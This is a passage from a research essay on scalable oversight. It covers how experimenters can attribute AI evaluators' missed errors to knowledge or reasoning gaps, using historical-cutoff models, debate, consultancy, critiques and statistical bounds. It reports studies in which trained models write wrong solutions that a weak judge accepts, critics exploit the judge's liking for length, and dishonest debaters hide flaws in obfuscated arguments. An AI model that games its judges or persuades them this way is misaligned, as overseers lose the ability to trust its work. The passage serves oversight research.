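Waiting also produces an uneven sample of errors. A mistake that costs people money, like Moonwell's, tends to surface quickly, but one in a proof that nobody uses may never surface. Errors that humans could recognize only with knowledge they never acquire will always be missing from the sample.

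### Evaluators from the past

Some researchers have built models whose knowledge is already out of date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. Apart from accidental leaks, its training data contains nothing about Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers or the 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind photocopiers. Levine and colleagues want to learn whether such models can arrive at later discoveries themselves. An experimenter could also use one as an evaluator, since the experimenter already has the knowledge it lacks.

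Two later discoveries would make a useful comparison. Until 1956, textbooks generally said that humans have 48 chromosomes, when the number is 46. Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to another fifth power. In 1966, Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found a counterexample by computer:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

An evaluator from 1930 might approve a report that contains either false claim. Giving the evaluator the later fact should expose the error in both cases. Extra time could expose only the error about fifth powers, because the counterexample can be found by arithmetic, while chromosomes have to be counted under a microscope. This comparison would test the coincidence argument on real discoveries instead of invented guild seals.

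Current models are probably too weak for the fifth-power test. When Levine and colleagues gave talkie examples of modern computer code and asked for new programs, it succeeded only with one-line programs and small changes to the examples. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a smaller model, TypewriterLM, on text from 1700 to 1913. In their tests on ARC, a set of school science questions, TypewriterLM answered 43.3% of the easier questions correctly, talkie 55.8%, and a modern model with 4 billion parameters 77.4%. On the harder questions, TypewriterLM scored 27.9%, little better than guessing, which would score about 25%. If such a model failed to find the counterexample with extra time, we would learn little about stronger evaluators.

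Later knowledge also leaks into these models. The model talkie can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and give some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany. A catalogue may date a modern document too early, and an old book may contain an introduction or footnotes that an editor added decades later. Talkie's conversational training created another leak, because Levine and colleagues used modern Claude models to judge its replies and provide practice conversations. Luo and colleagues reduced this risk by building TypewriterLM's practice replies from words in historical sources, plus a short list of common function words. An evaluator that had learned the number of chromosomes from a modern footnote would catch the error without help, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that knowledge from 1930 was enough.

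Levine and colleagues also built a "modern twin" with the same design as talkie, trained on text from the web. The two models differ in the quality of their training text as well as in what they know, because software that converts scanned pages into text makes many mistakes. In a controlled test, a model trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. The twin may therefore reason better as well as know more. When Levine and colleagues removed questions that would make no sense in 1930, the gap between the models shrank by only about half.

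For more recent discoveries, an experimenter could compare versions of a model from consecutive years. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces a collection of Polish texts from before 1918, mentions two such families: ChronoGPT, with yearly versions from 1999 to 2024, and TiMaGPT, with twelve versions from 2011 to 2022. If a 2015 discovery exposed an error, the 2016 version of TiMaGPT should have information about the discovery that the 2014 version lacks. But TiMaGPT's models are only as large as the smallest version of GPT-2, so they would review difficult work poorly.

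Telling a strong modern model to forget everything after a certain date would be much easier, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a paper on using historical models to study human psychology, notes that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when its connection to the question is indirect. Fine-tuning a modern model on old texts doesn't solve the problem either. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with a knowledge cutoff, does not count a fine-tuned modern model as having one.

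Disguising the discovery is a little more promising. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test in which a modern model had to decide which of two rival explanations was a reinterpretation, using three episodes from the history of science and two invented ones. The model was right 87% of the time with the original names but only 48% of the time, about chance, when the names were replaced, so it had mostly been relying on memory rather than judgment. The exception was relativity, which the model always got right because it could recognise the formula even with the symbols renamed.

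### Limits on the share of each cause

Suppose an experimenter has confirmed 40 missed errors through specialists, contradictions and hindsight. They can test 25 of these by giving the evaluator the missing fact, and they find that knowledge gaps caused 15 of those misses. The experimenter can't test the remaining 15 of the 40, because nobody can yet supply what the evaluator lacked.

Of the 25 misses that the experimenter tested, 15 (60%) were knowledge gaps, but the share may be different among the 15 untested misses. If none of those is a knowledge gap, the share among all 40 is 15/40 = 37.5%. If all of them are, it is 30/40 = 75%. The true share for these 40 misses is between those figures. Statisticians call such limits worst-case bounds, or Manski bounds after the economist Charles Manski, who developed them for data with missing outcomes.

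The distance between the limits, 37.5 percentage points, is the share of misses that nobody has tested. Collecting more misses of the same kind would not narrow it. With 400 misses, 250 of them testable and 150 proving to be knowledge gaps, the limits would be the same. Testing ten of the 15 untested misses would reduce the distance to 12.5 points, which is a good reason to store reviews for later.

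The range also narrows if we assume that knowledge gaps are at least as common among the untested misses as among the tested ones. The share then lies between 60% and 75%. This assumption is plausible when the untested errors depend on discoveries that no human has made. It would be wrong if most of them depend on familiar facts and very long chains of inference.

The share of reasoning gaps needs its own limits, because subtracting the share of knowledge gaps from 100% would overlook any misses that either aid alone could repair. If extra time alone would have exposed 14 of the 25 tested errors, the share of reasoning gaps lies between 14/40 = 35% and 29/40 = 72.5%. The 15 knowledge gaps and 14 reasoning gaps among the 25 tested errors add up to 29, so at least four of those errors must have been repairable by either aid.

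### Errors that nobody has found

These limits apply only to confirmed misses. To estimate how many other misses there are, an experimenter can use capture-recapture, a method from ecology. Ecologists who want to count the fish in a lake catch some, mark them and release them. If 40% of the marked fish turn up in a later catch, that catch probably contains about 40% of all the fish.

Reviewers can do the same with errors. Suppose two reviewers independently search work that an evaluator approved. One finds 30 errors and the other finds 20, with 12 in common. The second reviewer found 12 of the 30 errors that the first reviewer found, or 40%. If the second reviewer also found 40% of all the errors, the total is 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50. Together, the reviewers found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different errors, so about 12 remain unseen.

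The estimate depends on only 12 matches. A standard correction for small samples changes the total to 49, with a standard error of about 6, so the number of unseen errors could easily be close to zero or above 20. Someone must also confirm that the reported errors are real. If six of the errors that only the first reviewer reported were false alarms, the uncorrected total would fall to 24 × 20 ÷ 12 = 40.

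The more serious problem is that some errors may be beyond both reviewers. Suppose the work contains 80 errors, 30 of which depend on a concept or chain of inference that neither reviewer can follow. Of the other 50, the first reviewer finds 60% and the second finds 40%, independently of each other. They will still find about 30 and 20 errors, with 12 in common, so the estimate will still be 50, but 42 errors will remain unseen instead of 12. The counts cannot reveal the additional 30 because capture-recapture estimates only the number of errors that the reviewers had some chance of finding.

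A milder shared weakness has a similar effect. If both reviewers find the same errors easier to spot, their findings will tend to overlap more than chance would produce, and the estimate will be too low. Reviewers from different specialties can make the estimate too high. If a lawyer finds 30 errors and an engineer finds 20, with only four in common, the method estimates 150 errors, even if the overlap is small only because they looked at different parts of the work.

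Adding human reviewers helps when they have different gaps in their knowledge, but it can't supply knowledge that no human has. AI reviewers may also share gaps with one another. An experimenter can plant errors to measure how many the reviewers catch, but only errors the experimenter already understands.

Undetected misses also widen the range of possible shares for each cause. If there were 12 beyond the 40 confirmed misses, knowledge gaps could account for anywhere from 15 of 52 (29%) to 42 of 52 (81%). If a shared gap hid another 30, the range would be 15 of 82 (18%) to 72 of 82 (88%).

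## Letting AI systems supply the missing knowledge or reasoning

If no human can supply the knowledge or reasoning an evaluator lacks, an AI system might. The AI that derived the knowledge could explain its work, and another model of similar ability could criticise or check it. An experimenter could then run the supplied-knowledge and supplied-reasoning conditions without a human expert. But if nobody can confirm that the help is correct, an evaluator who changes their verdict may have learned something or merely been persuaded.

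### What each kind of help contains

A full explanation supplies both facts and reasoning, while a lemma by itself comes closer to supplying only knowledge. A critique names a suspected error and gives a reason for suspecting it. Even if the reason adds nothing, knowing where to look may be enough for the evaluator to find the error.

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the evaluator acts as judge. Each debater can offer facts and reasoning and attack the other's, so the judge has some reason to doubt both. A second model that checks the work independently may give only a verdict. An evaluator who adopts that verdict in place of their own judgment still doesn't know the missing fact and still can't carry out the inference.

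The AI that made the error may not supply the knowledge the evaluator is missing. It may lack the fact that would expose an honest mistake, and if it misled the evaluator deliberately, it has the fact but also a motive to withhold it. Asking for a fresh check can still help with honest mistakes, because checking is often easier than solving. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), five models solved 60% to 74% of programming and logic tasks by themselves but were right 76% to 91% of the time when they judged proposed answers.

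### How AI help can confirm itself

The two-by-two design sets k = 1 when the evaluator has the missing knowledge. A false lemma isn't knowledge, so an evaluator who receives one still has k = 0, even if the experimenter records k = 1. The experiment becomes circular when the same AI is used to confirm both the lemma and the answer key.

Suppose an AI wrongly concludes that step 12 of a sound proof is an error and gives the evaluator a false lemma that supports this conclusion. If the evaluator then rejects the proof, an experimenter using the AI's answer key will record that the evaluator caught the error and had missed it earlier for lack of knowledge. The experimenter would record the same result if the error were real and the lemma true.

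An independent answer key would show whether the new verdict was an improvement, but it would not show that the lemma was true, because an evaluator can reach the right verdict through a false lemma. The experimenter therefore needs separate evidence for the verdict and for the help. Lean can provide both in formal mathematics, but few other fields have a comparable tool.

People who use AI at work often have to decide whether to accept a model's answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares them to the judge in a consultancy, an experimental setup in which one model argues for an answer and responds to a weaker judge's questions. In earlier consultancies with human judges, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An AI's help can therefore widen the gap in knowledge or reasoning that the experimenter wants it to close.

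### True and false help of equal fluency

An experimenter can measure how much of the effect is persuasion by using pieces of work with known answers. Half of the pieces contain an error. An AI writes a true critique of each faulty piece and a false critique of each sound one, matched in length, tone and detail. Evaluators judge each piece before and after reading its critique. The table shows two invented results.

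| Share of evaluators who reject the work | Faulty work, true critique | Sound work, false critique |
|---|---|---|
| Before the critique | 20% | 10% |
| After it, if evaluators are mostly persuaded | 70% | 55% |
| After it, if evaluators mostly check the critique | 70% | 15% |

If a true critique produces an improvement of 50 percentage points and a false one raises rejections by 45 points, only about 5 points of the improvement depend on the critique being true. If the false critique raises rejections by 5 points, about 45 do. An experimenter who tested only true critiques would see the same improvement in both cases.

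Another group should receive faulty work with a critique that blames a sound step. Evaluators who believe the critique will reject the work for the wrong reason, so the experimenter should count the error as caught only if they name it.

The true and false critiques should match in style, but they should not be adjusted until they are equally convincing. A true critique may convince more people because it holds up when they check it, and such an adjustment would remove the effect the experimenter wants to measure. The test is also limited in a way that no adjustment can fix, because evaluators may recognize false help about material that humans understand but still believe false help about knowledge that only an AI has.

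Consultancy experiments already come close to this test, because researchers usually assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued for assigned statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. The human judges were right 51.3% of the time before the consultancy and 48.8% afterwards. We would expect this result if true and false arguments were equally persuasive, but also if neither persuaded anyone.

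Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also examined cases in which the consultant chose which answer to argue for. The AI judges were about as likely to accept its wrong choices as its right ones. This may be partly because the consultant chose wrongly on the harder questions, where the judges were also weaker.

### Rejecting a solution without finding its error

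An evaluator can correctly judge a solution to be flawed without understanding the error. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban, with experts' notes on the errors in the flawed ones. One part has 191 difficult science questions, each with a correct solution and a subtly flawed one. Models had to classify each solution as correct or flawed and identify the first error in the flawed ones.

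| Model | Correct solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | First error identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.2% | 68.1% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 74.9% | 41.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.7% | 95.8% | 53.4% |
| o3-mini | 55.5% | 95.8% | 61.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.1% | 92.1% | 65.4% |

These models are now old, but the gap between the last two columns matters for any experiment that scores only verdicts. OpenAI's o3-mini rejected nearly all the flawed solutions, but in at least a third of those rejections it had not identified the right error. It also rejected 44.5% of the correct solutions, so some of its apparent success came from rejecting solutions too readily.

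Giving a model the correct solution alongside the flawed one narrowed the gap somewhat. The model then identified the same first error as the experts 73.8% of the time. Some of the remaining mismatches may reflect real uncertainty about which step went wrong first, and others may come from the AI grader that compared the descriptions.

Recchia and colleagues also found that AI explanations can support the right verdict with bad reasons. They used GPT-4 to write arguments for the correct verdict on 648 programming solutions, and human annotators found problems in 323 of the arguments. In a separate test, models read arguments that gave the right verdict but misdescribed the error in the code. The best model identified the flaw in the argument only 23.6% of the time, and the human baseline was 26.4%, though low agreement among the human experts suggests the task was partly ambiguous. If an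 experimenter gave an evaluator such an argument as help, the evaluator could reach the correct verdict and seem to have gained the missing knowledge, even though the argument's description of the error was false.

### Debates with and without hidden information

Early experiments on AI debate mostly created a knowledge gap by hiding a text from the judge. Khan and colleagues (2024) had debaters quote relevant passages from stories the judges couldn't read, and found that debate helped the judges answer questions about those stories. Kenton and colleagues repeated the comparison on three such tasks and added six others, including mathematics, logic and science questions, in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

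When the text was hidden from judges, debate helped all but the weakest, but every judge did better still when given the text. Debate therefore provided only part of the benefit of supplying the missing knowledge directly. When nothing was hidden, debate gave judges weaker than the debaters little or no advantage over answering alone. These results fit the idea that debaters can pass on facts more easily than they can make up for a judge's weaker reasoning, although the two groups of tasks also used different questions.

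Newer results are more encouraging for tasks where nothing is hidden from the judge. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, one model proposed and defended an answer, and the judge always saw the full problem and the answer. In the debate version, a critic could agree or disagree. The gains below are in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. The last two columns show how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

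| Debater / judge | Gain from adding a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what it said. (With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points.) Neither condition held in the last two rows, so we can't tell from five pairs of models how much each one matters. Still, the gpt-oss judge checked far less once a critic was present, so a critic meant to add reasoning may have replaced some of the judge's own.

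Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This helps experimenters, because a single critique is much easier to control than a long debate.

Carro and colleagues tested debate with human judges. In the debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards, a statistically significant gain, while accuracy in the consultancy group barely changed. But the debate group started 10 points lower. The percentages imply 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so the 9-point difference in final accuracy has a standard error of nearly 8 points. The comparison between debate and consultancy is therefore less certain than the gain within the debate group suggests.

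The researchers also tested whether judges learned anything they could use elsewhere. Some judges read a debate about one aspect of a topic and then answered a question about another. For example, someone who learns from a debate on US policy that supersonic airliners existed can use this fact to interpret a later crash. The judges answered the related question correctly 58.4% of the time, but the 95% interval ran from 49% to 67%, so they may have done no better than chance.

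Results varied more among AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Google's small Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the same as guessing. Gemma seems to have abandoned correct answers because of the debate, even though it had the knowledge to answer those questions.

The risk of persuasion grows if developers train models on a judge's verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker model, acting as the judge, accepted its solutions. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept. When they also trained the model to act as a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%.

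But in preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's messages grew long, and it won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but also excluded explanations that might have helped. An experimenter who takes critiques from a model trained this way should include false ones in the test, because the training rewards whatever changes the judge's mind.

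### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate has a deeper problem when neither debater can locate the error. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard claims, at least one of which is false. The honest debater may be sure that the argument is wrong but unable to say where. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, checking one step at random finds the error 0.1% of the time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that this obfuscated-arguments problem also arose naturally in earlier experiments.

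One theoretical solution, doubly-efficient debate, requires debaters to write out an argument in enough detail for a human to judge every part. An honest debater can then win without doing vastly more work than the opponent. But the full argument may be extremely long, and debate was attractive because the judge would have to examine only a small part of it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different game. A prover divides the argument into claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. Suppose the argument has 1,000 claims and the estimator gives each a 99.9% chance of being true. If neither theprover nor the estimator knows which claim is false, the prover can't reliably pick out a probability that is wrong. Yet if errors in the claims are independent, the chance that all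 of them are true is only 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the argument shouldn't be accepted.

The same caution can defeat a correct argument that needs every one of its 1,000 steps. The protocol therefore guarantees success for an honest prover only if it can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its claims change slightly. A program that passes many overlapping tests might meet this requirement better than a long proof would. An honest estimator doesn't need stability to win on average against a false argument. (An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability, which three of the authors found and corrected.)

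This would be an improvement for evaluators, who could reject an obfuscated argument without finding its flaw. But it wouldn't help an experimenter explain an earlier miss, because the experimenter still has no fact to supply and the AI systems can't provide the reasoning needed to find one.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Using several models as checkers helps only if they tend to miss different errors. Suppose each checker misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, two checkers will both miss 1% and three will all miss 0.1%. But if 6% of errors rest on a false claim that all the models learned, two checkers will both miss about 6.2% and three will all miss about 6.0%. Adding more checkers can't bring the figure below 6%, and an experimenter who treated their agreement as an answer key would never see those errors.

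A model that debates itself may repeat its own mistakes when checking its answers. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the same model proposed and criticised each answer, and most of the critic's mistakes were approvals of wrong answers rather than false objections to right ones. Repeated mistakes would explain this pattern, but it could also occur with any critic that found the errors hard to spot.

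Carro and colleagues provide some evidence on mixed groups. They told AI judges to hold either a true or a false belief about a topic, showed them a debate and then had them discuss it in panels of seven. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. When the panel was drawn from five models, minority judges abandoned a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the uniform panels' accuracy fell slightly.

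The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not come only from using different models. More importantly, the experimenters assigned the false beliefs. The result suggests that varied judges correct one another better when some start with the truth, but it doesn't measure how often models from different companies independently learn the same falsehood. Experimenters can estimate how often this happens with known errors, but it may happen more often with errors nobody has found.

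### Evaluators with adjustable limits

AI systems can also serve as the evaluators, which makes the two-by-two design much easier to run. An experimenter can give one copy of a model a lemma and withhold it from another, then let each think for 10,000 or 100,000 tokens. Model size is easy to vary too, but changing it can alter both knowledge and reasoning.

A larger thinking budget doesn't guarantee better reasoning. In 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, asking judges to write out their reasoning tended to lower their accuracy or make no significant difference. The researchers suspect that weak judges relied on their own reasoning and disregarded better reasoning from the debaters. An experimenter should check that extra budget improves performance on similar errors with known answers before ruling out a reasoning gap as the cause of a persistent miss.

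Repeated attempts can help sort the misses first. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied wrong solutions to hard mathematics problems by Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They restarted each model from several points in its own solution, usually 8 or 16 times per point in their main collection, and counted how often it went on to reach the correct answer. This gave three kinds of failure:

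- In a capability gap, the success rate never exceeded 10% from any point they tested, including the start.
- In a near miss, the rate still exceeded 10% at the last point they tested, so another attempt had a reasonable chance of success.
- In a single-step failure, the model could have recovered until a particular step, such as a sign error, after which the rate stayed at or below 10%.

Capability gaps were the most common failures at both sizes. For near misses and single-step failures, the model evidently had enough knowledge and reasoning to succeed at least some of the time. A capability gap could come from missing knowledge, insufficient reasoning or both, so an experimenter should use the two-by-two design on these failures. If a model succeeds in 0 of 16 attempts by itself and 12 of 16 with a lemma, luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

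The same procedure could test an AI evaluator, counting an attempt as successful if it names the real error. But sorting the attempts requires knowing the right answer. Subhnil and colleagues tried to avoid repeated attempts by training small classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activity. A probe trained to predict whether an answer was correct missed 81% of single-step failures and 47% of near misses by the 8-billion-parameter model. No single probe located the failing step more accurately than a simple rule based on solution length. Probes of this kind can't yet replace an answer key, even on problems where an answer key is available to train them.

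### Aided experts and aided novices

Cotra suggests giving AI assistance to both experts and novices. Researchers would then train one version of a model on the aided experts' judgments and another on the aided novices' judgments. If the assistance works well enough, a person's own expertise should matter little, and the two versions should behave alike.

Disagreement between the groups would show that at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret. Suppose both groups always follow the same assistant, which is wrong 10% of the time. They will agree on every case and both be wrong on 10% of them. This looks exactly like the success Cotra hoped for, but neither group has contributed anything.

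An experimenter could test whether experts and novices are deferring to an AI assistant by using two assistants from different developers and assigning each to half of the experts and half of the novices. If verdicts depend more on which assistant people used than on their skill, both groups are probably deferring to it. The experimenter could also insert false help into cases with known answers. If experts rejected 60% of it and novices rejected 10%, expertise would still matter, even if the groups agreed on most other cases. Equal rejection rates of 60% would be a better sign than equal rates of 10%, because both groups would be catching most of the false help.

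This comparison is most useful when a model is only slightly ahead of the experts, because their knowledge of related problems may help them notice when an assistant's help is wrong. When an error depends on knowledge that an AI derived itself, the experts may know no more about it than the novices. The two groups could then agree because they lack the same fact, even if their assistants came from different developers.
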